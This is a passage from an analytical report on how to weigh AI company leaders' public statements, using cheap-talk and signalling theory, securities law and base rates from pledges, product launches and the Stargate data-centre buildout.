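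How much a statement reveals depends heavily on what the executive wants from the listener. A chip buyer doesn't want its supplier to overbuild without limit, because the buyer may end up paying for the excess. Someone selling shares nearly always prefers a higher price, so enthusiasm addressed to investors may convey nothing. If Altman's wish to add a gigawatt of compute every week is informative, it is best read as "very large" rather than as a figure to use in calculations.

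Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. The model is harder to apply to a real person, because outsiders don't know b, the gap between what the speaker and the listener want. Altman held no OpenAI shares when it restructured, but he may have other reasons to want the company to be huge. The formula also gives only the most that talk can convey. There is always another stable outcome, in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them.

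### When only the serious will pay

A speaker whose words aren't believed can sometimes convince people by doing something that takes effort or sacrifice. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how education could serve this purpose in the job market. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if a degree takes much less effort for able people, only they will find it worthwhile. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

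The condition is easy to write down. Let G be what a company gains if others believe it is serious. A costly signal separates serious companies from pretenders when

cost to a serious company < G < cost to a pretender

Suppose an AI company gains $2 billion if a chip supplier believes it will buy chips, because the supplier will then reserve factory capacity for it. The supplier asks for a $3 billion deposit, which it will count towards the price of the chips and keep if the company doesn't buy them. A company that means to buy loses only the interest on the money, perhaps $200 million, so it pays. A company that doesn't mean to buy would lose $3 billion to gain $2 billion, so it refuses. If the deposit were $1 billion, both would pay, and the supplier would learn nothing from it. A refundable deposit of any size would be nearly as useless.

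The headline value of a deal is therefore a poor measure of how serious a company is. The penalty for walking away is a better one, provided the company itself would pay it, not a partner. Even a large penalty can fail to deter a desperate company from bluffing. If a company is about to run out of money, convincing the supplier might be worth much more to it than $3 billion, so it might take the risk.

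Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that people share most information without signals of this kind. Companies usually talk about a plan long before they pay for it, and an outsider who disregards their words and waits for the payment may learn of the plan too late to do anything about it.

### Several audiences at once

Investors, lawmakers, potential recruits and rival companies all hear the same Altman interview and draw different conclusions from it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that adding an audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest.

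Suppose a company wants investors to think it is far ahead of its rivals, whether or not it is, and wants lawmakers to think it isn't, since lawmakers might regulate a leader more strictly. The invented numbers below show what the company gains or loses when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| The truth | Investors | Lawmakers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is far ahead | +5 | −4 | +1 |
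| The company is not far ahead | −5 | +6 | +1 |

A company that is behind would lie to investors in a private meeting, and a company that is ahead would lie to lawmakers in one, so neither audience can trust what it hears in private. In public, the company has to tell both audiences the same thing. It then does best by telling the truth, because the total payoff from doing so is positive whether it is ahead or behind. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the balance between the audiences. If the lawmakers' reaction were worth only −1 when the company is ahead and +1 when it is behind, the totals would be +4 and −4, and the company would claim to be ahead either way.

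An extra audience can also spoil communication that would have worked in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A company might tell a supplier candidly how many chips it needs, because both lose if the order is wrong. On a livestream, rivals are also listening, and the company may prefer a number that discourages them from competing. The rivals may instead respond by building more themselves.

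When Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project, no one in the room had both the knowledge to contradict him and a reason to do so.

In November 2025, Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, a statement that reached lenders as well as voters. A hint of state support would have reassured lenders, but it was also what annoyed many voters. Altman gave up a chance to reassure lenders in order to please voters, which makes his public denial more informative than a private assurance to a senator would have been. The sacrifice was probably small, however, because the White House had already ruled out a bailout and lenders had little hope of one.

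Sometimes a speaker does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. The boss may keep both by not revealing who will get it, since the candidate passed over would leave on finding out. A company can likewise use a phrase like "when we are ready" to keep up the hopes of both investors who want an early share listing and researchers who worry about what a listing would do to its priorities.

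Altman gave up part of that ambiguity in September 2026. Asked about an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, he answered, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on how industry and governments could work together. The date was unwelcome to any shareholder who hoped to sell soon, and anyone can check it at the end of the year. The reason he gave is harder to check, and it was likely to please lawmakers and safety-minded staff whether or not it was the main one.

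### What securities law adds

US law can make public statements legally risky for a company around a share offering. Companies and their lawyers call this time the "quiet period", a term the statutes don't define. According to *Quiet period*, a page the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes for investors, it lasts at least from the day a company files its registration statement, the disclosure document for the offering, until SEC staff declare it effective. During that time, the company must be careful about anything that could count as an offer of shares. The SEC and the courts interpret "offer" broadly, including remarks that might stir up public interest in the company. The company may still release factual business information and limited news about its listing plans.

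Lawyers call a breach of these limits gun-jumping. *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows* (freewritings.law, 2018) explains that the SEC may make the company delay its offering or warn investors in writing that it may have broken the law. People who bought shares in an unlawful offering can also demand their money back. Someone who paid $10,000 and later sold for $6,000 could claim the $4,000 difference plus interest, less any dividends. The buyer doesn't have to show that anybody lied, because the breach itself is grounds for the claim. For a company raising tens of billions of dollars, a careless interview followed by a fall in the share price could be very expensive. OpenAI has therefore had good reason to watch what Altman says about its prospects since its confidential filing in June 2026.

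Federal fraud law covers private companies when they sell shares, so OpenAI could already face claims over false statements to its investors. The registration statement carries more legal risk. SEC chairman Paul Atkins explained in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* (May 2026) that section 11 of the Securities Act holds a company to a stricter standard of liability for important errors and omissions in that document. A revenue figure there therefore deserves more trust than the same figure in a podcast.

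Forecasts get gentler treatment, but only for some companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can escape liability in a private lawsuit over a projection or a statement of its plans in any of three ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision.
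- The person suing cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

This safe harbour is why executives of listed companies open investor calls with a warning. It covers only companies that already file regular public reports, as does the parallel safe harbour for claims under the Securities Exchange Act. OpenAI does not qualify while it is private, and forecasts connected with its IPO would not qualify either, because Congress explicitly excluded IPO forecasts.

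Congress did not explain the exclusion in the statute. A likely reason is that IPO buyers have no series of past public reports against which to judge a forecast, and the company gains most from optimism at that time. In Sobel and Crawford's model, this is when b, the gap between the speaker's and listener's interests, is largest and the listener knows least. The SEC can change the exclusion by rule.

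Private companies do have some protection. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can shield a forecast if it came with adequate warnings and the speaker did not mean to deceive. The doctrine covers both public and private companies, according to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). Courts also tolerate vague optimism, which they call puffery. If an executive says that the future looks incredible, a judge will usually hold that no sensible investor would rely on it. The safe harbour's protection for "immaterial" statements leads to much the same result.

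A precise, false claim can create serious legal risk for the speaker, while a vague, cheerful one creates almost none. Executives who are preparing an offering therefore have a legal reason to be vague even when they have nothing to hide. Their lawyers would recommend vagueness either way, so it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that they are hiding something. A specific promise at such a time is much more informative, because the speaker made it against that advice or after the lawyers had checked it.

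These legal risks may fall. Atkins called the gun-jumping rules a "spider web" and asked his staff to prepare changes. He also pointed out that the SEC now lets companies go public with a provision that sends shareholders' securities claims to arbitration instead of court. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, investors may also find it hard to bring a section 11 claim against a company that lists its existing shares directly, without a traditional IPO. A separate set of SEC proposals would relax the communication rules for companies that have already listed, and could affect offerings in 2027, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*. Anyone comparing Altman's remarks before and after a listing will need to check which rules applied.

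### Reputation, staff and recruits

This analysis may understate what a speaker risks by making a statement. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left reputation out of their model, but Altman has been speaking to the same investors, officials and journalists for years. If they catch him exaggerating, they can discount what he says next.

The risk of losing a reputation for accuracy restrains speakers more when they care about the long term and are likely to be caught. Suppose an exaggeration is worth 10 today, and a reputation for accuracy is worth 2 a year from next year on, with each year counting for 10% less than the one before. The reputation is then worth 18 in total, so the speaker does better by being honest. If the speaker cares only about the next three years, the reputation is worth 4.9, and the speaker does better by exaggerating. The same is true over the long term if listeners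 would notice the exaggeration only half the time, because the expected loss is then 9. An executive who thinks the next few years will decide the AI race has a short horizon. A forecast without a number or a date is also very hard to prove wrong.

The evidence on Altman himself is mixed. Investors reportedly put billions more into OpenAI seven months after the New Yorker published its allegations about him. They may not punish him for careless statements, or his reputation may have led them long ago to stop relying on his words and judge the company by its products and revenue.

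Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, speakers in a game based on Sobel and Crawford's model revealed more than the theory predicts, and listeners relied on them more. The paper attributes this to limits on how far ahead people reason, so it is risky to expect the same of a chief executive whose advisers think through every answer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the more general case in which lying is possible but has a downside for the speaker, which is probably closer to Altman's position than either pure cheap talk or a sworn document.

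Employees can also make it harder for a company to abandon a goal it has announced. A noble goal attracts people who believe in it, and some of them will object or leave if the company changes course. AI researchers are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them, so the company has to take that threat seriously. The threat of departures reportedly ended OpenAI's 2017 "countries plan". A public goal can therefore strongly constrain a company, even if its leader announced the goal mainly to recruit people.

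Pressure from employees works only for promises that they care about and can observe. Staff who own shares also have a reason to accept changes that make the company more valuable, and when the most committed people leave, those who remain may resist less. Employees can also use their power to support the chief executive, as they did in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board took Altman back.

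The following questions help to place a statement somewhere between free and expensive:

- What does the speaker lose if the statement proves false or the company changes its mind, and would a company that never meant it lose more?
- What does the speaker want the listener to do, and is there a point at which the speaker would want less of it?
- Who else was listening, and did the statement disappoint any of them?
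- Could an outsider show by a particular date that it was wrong?
- Did it appear in an interview, a contract or a registration statement, and which liability rules applied at the time?
- Did people join or stay at the company because of it, and can they see whether the company is keeping to it?

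## How often executives and AI companies do what they say

To judge whether a lab leader will follow through on a statement, a reader needs a base rate as well as an estimate of what the speaker gave up by making it. Nobody seems to have counted how often the heads of AI companies do what they announce. But researchers have studied related questions, such as how often technology firms ship products on the promised date and what AI companies did after signing public pledges.

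Most of this research starts with statements and checks what followed, so it measures follow-through rates rather than base rates. A listener can use a follow-through rate as the estimate and adjust it only for details that set the case apart, such as who spoke or how much money was at stake.

### Forecasts by finance chiefs

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, to forecast the S&P 500's return over the coming year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. If they had judged their uncertainty well, 80% of their ranges would have contained the actual return. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) that only 36.3% did, and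 that even in the calmest quarters the share was only 59%.

The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Based on past returns, it needed to be 42.2 points wide, about 2.9 times as wide, to catch the middle 80% of outcomes. The hit rate gives a similar ratio. On a bell curve, a range that holds 80% of outcomes extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, and one that holds 36.3% extends only 0.47, so the first is about 2.7 times as wide. If an executive is 80% sure that next year's revenue will be between $40 billion and $50 billion, a listener might therefore widen that to roughly $31 billion to $59 billion.

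That correction is rough. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same number, so the 13,346 forecasts can be checked against only about ten years of share prices, including the crash of 2008. Only 5% to 8% of the executives replied to a typical survey. Finance chiefs also have no control over the S&P 500, whereas a chief executive has some control over the company's own plans.

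Ben-David and his co-authors partly answer the last objection. They found that finance chiefs who gave too narrow a range for the market also tended to do so for the returns on their own firms' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, though the data can't show that overconfidence was the cause. The study separates overconfidence about precision from optimism, so its finding is a reason to widen an executive's range but not to lower it.

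### Products that ship late

Launch dates are much closer to what AI companies announce. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), wrote to 1,252 senior marketing executives at computer hardware, software and telecommunications firms and asked about the most recent product each firm had announced before its release. Of the 113 products in the final sample, 80 (70.8%) came out late. Those 80 were late by an average of 9.3 weeks, and the longest delay was a year.

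Announced dates were usually wrong, but the average delay was only about 6.6 weeks, with punctual products counted as zero. An older study that Wu and his co-authors cite found worse delays in software, with 47% of 123 important products announced between 1985 and 1995 arriving more than three months late.

Delays were longer when a firm had announced the product to head off or answer a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. They were shorter when departments worked well together and senior managers insisted on punctuality. There was weaker evidence that dominant firms and firms with powerful partners were more punctual. Delays were also longer when a new product threatened sales of an old one. Wu and colleagues had expected firms to hurry in that case, since customers would stop buying the old product while they waited for the new one.

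A listener can adjust the overall rate for one of these details. A 29% chance that a product is on time is odds of 0.41. Suppose announcements aimed at a rival are 1.5 times as common among late products as among punctual ones. (This ratio is invented, because the study estimated only lengths of delay.) Dividing 0.41 by 1.5 gives odds of 0.27, so a product announced this way has about a 21% chance of being on time.

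The survey has weaknesses. About one in six executives replied, they were reporting on their own firms, and the sample may have missed products that were never released. The data are also more than twenty years old. An AI company today can release a "preview" to a few thousand customers and say it met its date, which a disk drive maker could not easily do.

Listed companies can lose market value when they miss a date. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 firms that admitted a product would be late and found that the news cut their market value by 5.25% on average. OpenAI has no daily share price, so for now a delay can't lower its market value as quickly.

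### Building projects

AI companies' most expensive announcements are about construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected data for decades on how large projects turn out. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner reported that nearly 48% of big projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier gave corresponding figures of 50%, 8% and 0.5% for more than 22,000 projects.

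The spread between those figures matters more than any one of them. About half of the projects kept to their budgets, but almost none delivered everything the company promised, so the share of promises that count as kept depends on which test an observer uses.

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg wrote that nine out of ten megaprojects overrun their budgets. This much-quoted figure looks inconsistent with the newer ones because it covers only megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, while the newer database includes many smaller projects. For a data centre that costs tens of billions, the higher overrun rate may be the better starting point.

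The type of project makes a large difference too. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types, after removing inflation. These are some of the types most relevant to AI infrastructure:

| Type of project | Number studied | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
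| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

The list doesn't include data centres, and it isn't obvious which of the listed project types they most resemble. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think projects go well when builders repeat one standard unit many times, as with solar panels. A data centre partly fits this pattern because it is full of identical racks. But it also needs a building, a lot of new electronics and often its own power supply, each of which has a worse record than solar farms.

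In the information technology row, the average overrun was 73%, but only 18% of projects ran more than 50% over budget. If the other 82% came in on budget on average, those 18% must have cost an average of about five times their estimates. A few very large overruns raise the average so much that it describes hardly any of the projects.

These numbers probably make announcements look more reliable than they are. Flyvbjerg's team measured overruns from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build, and points out that they would look much larger against earlier estimates. Executives often announce a project well before that decision. The team also needed good written records, which better-run organisations are more likely to keep. Comparing final costs with estimates is also little help in judging projects that were announced but never built.

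### After signing a corporate pledge

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. They committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita read more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They focused on each company's governance guidelines, where boards set out whose interests the directors serve. Over roughly two years, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines. Nine of them changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 companies made proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26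 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing had not required any change.

Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was mostly for show. Only nine of 105 companies rewrote their guidelines, but the signers had not promised to do that, and a company could treat its workers better without changing them.

*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) instead compared the signers' conduct with that of other public companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signers were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia. Signing also predicted later improvements in commercial ratings of how companies treat employees and communities. Dammann and Lawrence suggest that signing was a credible signal because a chief executive who signs and then behaves otherwise risks public shaming, and that risk is greater for one who signed insincerely.

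Signers already had better ratings in 2019, however, so the statement may have identified companies that were going to behave well anyway. That is a serious problem for a government that hopes a pledge will change what companies do, but not for someone who only wants to predict it. The study is unusually useful because it compares signers with companies that didn't sign, and a likelihood ratio can't be estimated from signers alone. The ratio for leaving Russia seems to have been only a little above 1.

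### The White House commitments

AI companies have made pledges that outsiders can score more directly. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and reporting what they can and cannot do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

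The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year later than the others, came last with 13.3%. The points OpenAI missed included those for a programme to detect insider threats, a report on its model's limitations, and evidence that it gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

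OpenAI's score of 83.3% is not the chance that it will keep its next promise. The scorers relied on what companies published, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish the evidence, so some may have done more than their scores suggest. But Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was doing something else that worked against the commitment. All 30 questions counted equally, though some required far more of companies than others. The study also can't separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway to advertise the models.

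The differences between commitments are more informative than the ranking. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in a later passage, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable secrecy, because describing defences in detail helps attackers.

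Every company got credit for belonging to a forum for sharing information, but only seven got credit for one that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Joining a forum requires little of a company, while giving a model to official testers can delay a release or produce an embarrassing result.

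OpenAI's high score is still evidence in its favour, and critics who treat all of its promises as worthless have to explain it. The score supports trust in promises to publish, test or join something, when the cost is modest and the company can act alone. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, averaged 74.4%. A sensible starting estimate is that a large lab has about a three in four chance of keeping another pledge of this sort.

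### The Seoul pledge and what became of the documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a company says which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. Twenty companies eventually signed. By November 2025, eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

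Sixty percent of the signers kept a promise that any company could keep by writing a document. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published one, so the signers that didn't were smaller or less prominent.

Companies that published a framework kept the letter of the pledge. The framework's wording matters more for predicting what a company will do with a dangerous model, and most of it was loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

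Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important steps like pausing development. They think this vagueness makes companies' decisions hard to predict. It also makes any count of kept promises unreliable, because a company that said it "may consider" a pause can almost never be shown to have broken its word.

Companies can also change what they promised. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment. Companies' own accounts of the revisions omitted 30% of material changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

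The 75% is a share of changes, and most commitments in a revision may not change. Zhu counted 61 commitments and only five material changes when Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework. The study has one author, and AI models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks on it. The main coding assistant was a version of Claude, which Anthropic makes. Repeated runs by the same model agreed closely, but they could all contain the same errors.

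California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. That is small compared with the revenue a leading lab might lose by holding back a model, and a company may avoid the fine by rewriting a rule before the rule applies.

### Other lab leaders by the same test

Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, is the clearest example of a company rewriting a demanding promise. It built its reputation on caution, and its early framework said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

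In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that cited this decision. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included both safety researchers and committed opponents of AI regulation, so they probably did not all want the same thing from the company.

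One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while others continue, less careful labs will lead the field and the risk may not fall. But that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise, so it is a weak justification to anyone who relied on it. Anthropic did at least make the change openly. It has published marked-up copies of every revision of its framework since version 2.2, which no other company in Zhu's study does. Its September 2026 pledge to give evaluators access is too recent to score, and the best evidence will come from the evaluators.

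In March 2023, Elon Musk and the other signers of an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month. He announced it in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November.

Musk's release of Grok was less hypocritical than it looks, because the letter he signed asked only for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The six months had passed by the time Grok appeared, and xAI itself ranked the model below GPT-4. Musk also said that summer that he would have liked a pause but did not think one was realistic. Still, anyone who took his signature as a sign that he would stay out of the race was wrong within months. Calling for everyone to stop is weak evidence of what a lab leader will do if the others continue.

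xAI later explained changes to its safety framework less than its rivals explained theirs. Zhu found five versions of the framework but no account from the company of what had changed in any of the four revisions.

Meta scored 66.7% on the White House commitments, and one of its points depended heavily on the scorer's judgment. Wang's team gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, but noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have withheld the point, though a defender of encryption would say that private messages protect children too. Meta also scored zero on guarding model weights, but it was then giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to guard than OpenAI did.

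The White House commitments call for a public report with each significant new model. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Dozens of British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. A yes-or-no score taken in May would have counted the promise as kept, even though people who used the model in those three weeks didn't have the report when it was most useful to them. Google's 76.7% doesn't reflect any of this, since Wang's evidence stopped at the end of 2024.

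### Features that go with follow-through

Of the features that might predict whether a company keeps a promise, how easy the promise is to keep has the best support. Companies have been more reliable about joining a forum than about letting the government test a model, and about publishing a framework than about keeping a strict one. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also fits this pattern, because such a promise is easy to keep until the company has a model it would have to hold back. The time to worry about that kind of promise is therefore shortly before the company has such a model.

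Making a commitment specific and easy to check doesn't ensure that companies will keep it. The Seoul pledge was both, and eight of twenty companies still missed it. Precise wording does make it easier to tell whether a company kept its commitment. Wang's scorers attributed much of their initial disagreement to vague wording, and several of the commitments they studied were so broad that almost any effort would have satisfied them.

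Dates have a similar limitation, since seven in ten technology products in Wu's survey missed theirs. A date still helps a forecaster know when to check, and a short delay is a different kind of failure from an abandoned plan. A forecaster who gives a company an extra quarter will be right far more often than one who expects it to meet the exact date.

Companies probably keep promises more often when they control the outcome. The results on coordination between departments and the good record on publishing reports both suggest this. But none of these studies compares similar promises that differ only in how much the company controlled, so the size of the effect is a guess. If an OpenAI data-centre plan depends on lenders, a utility and a chip supplier, an outsider should lower their estimate of its chances for each one, though they can only guess by how much.

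No usable follow-through rate exists for some of the most important statements, because too few AI companies have promised to give up something valuable, such as a lead over their rivals, and then reached the point where they had to do it. Anthropic withdrew its promise, but one case isn't enough to distinguish a follow-through rate of 10% from one of 50%, since even at 50% a company would fail to follow through half the time.

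## Checking infrastructure announcements against contracts and construction

Altman's biggest promises concern data centres, and outsiders can check those better than most of what an AI company says. Building a data centre requires someone to sign a lease, borrow money, get a permit and put up buildings large enough to see in satellite images. A spending claim can pass through five steps in this process, and the press may report the same gigawatt as news at each one.

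| Step | What it establishes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company wants the project, or wants others to think so | Press releases and blog posts |
| Letter of intent | Two parties share an aim, usually with no duty to build or buy | Partners' announcements, especially verbs such as "explore" |
| Binding contract | Somebody owes money for walking away | Securities filings in which listed partners report revenue under contract but not yet earned |
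| Financing | Somebody has put up the money | Bond documents and partners' balance sheets |
| Working capacity | Chips are running | Permits, satellite images, suppliers' calls with investors |

Any of these can mislead. Listed suppliers often report their contracts as one total for all customers, which leaves a reader guessing at OpenAI's share. Developers can apply for grid power in several places for a single project, so applications overstate what anyone will build. They can also miss capacity. At least three of the seven original US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's main data-centre programme, will have their own gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of computing power.)

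For sites like those, an air-quality permit is more useful. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Texas had approved gas engines totaling 2,582 megawatts (MW) for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. The previous permit allowed only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs, so anyone who compared it with the announced size had grounds for doubt. The new permit removes that doubt but doesn't require anyone to build.

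Satellite images show how far construction has progressed but give only a rough idea of how much computing capacity is running. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI estimates how much power the chips in a building could draw by counting the cooling units outside, and the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two depending on fan speed. In April 2026, four buildings at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, looked finished, and Epoch AI put the working capacity at 0.6 gigawatts (GW). Then Oracle, which runs the site's computers, posted that only 0.2 GW was operating, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW.

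The 200 MW and 0.3 GW figures describe the same machines. The first is "IT power", which covers only the computers, and the second includes cooling and everything else on the site. Companies use both measures, often without specifying which. At Abilene, counting the whole site raises the figure by almost half.

### Who was to pay for Stargate

President Trump unveiled Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would provide the initial equity, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had begun in Texas, but the partners were still finalizing "definitive agreements", so parts of the plan were not yet under contract.

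The US government hosted the announcement, which included no federal grant, loan guarantee or shareholding, so American taxpayers had no direct investment to lose if the venture failed. McKay, in *SoftBank, OpenAI, and Oracle Launch $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Initiative*, accurately called it a private-sector project. The closest thing to state backing came from MGX, which S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) identified as an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates.

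The financing has not closely followed the original description. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Oracle owns the chips there. Under plans from 2025, Oracle will own the hardware at four more of the seven sites, and SoftBank will own it at only two. By April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described Stargate as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

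OpenAI has built very little. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company had no debt and only $46 million in quarterly capital spending. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of Abilene alone at $31.2 billion. OpenAI pays for that capacity over time, like a tenant. If it stopped paying, Oracle would still own the chips and owe Crusoe rent.

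### What is running

Abilene had 103 MW of IT power in late September 2025 and 206 MW by the end of that year. Two more buildings brought it to 412 MW by about late May 2026. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, for a total of 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW including cooling and other non-IT uses. Epoch extrapolated that date from how long an earlier building took, because Oracle gave none for the final pair.

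The Abilene data centre is slightly behind schedule. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. It had about 0.6 GW at the end of that month and probably passed 1 GW around the start of November. A regulatory filing listed the fourth building as finished by late March, and the building seems to have started operating about two months later. These delays are short for a building project of this size. The site is now the third-largest known AI data centre by IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there.

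None of the other six original Stargate sites had working capacity in April 2026. Together with Abilene, they should exceed 9 GW, but Epoch AI expected five of them to finish only in the last quarter of 2028. Stargate's four-year schedule ends in January 2029, so a one-quarter delay would push most of the planned capacity past the deadline.

OpenAI nevertheless declared one Stargate goal met years early. It wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had committed in January 2025 to "securing 10GW" in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark. The January announcement had mentioned dollars but not gigawatts. The conversion is at least reasonable, since *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, and more* put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, or $500 billion for 10 GW.

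The critic M.G. Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, accused OpenAI of moving the goalposts and changing the field as well. He has a point about who is building. Amazon, which was not among Stargate's founders, supplied 2 GW of the 3 GW that OpenAI added in the 90 days before its post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But OpenAI had signed for the capacity, which is what "securing" it means, so it reached the contract step early, though it is still a long way from the last step.

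| Plan | Announced | Contracted | Operating | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate in the US | $500 billion over four years (January 2025), later also 10 GW by 2029 | Over 10 GW (April 2026) | About 1.2 GW at Abilene (November 2026, estimate) | 12%, with 44% of the time gone |
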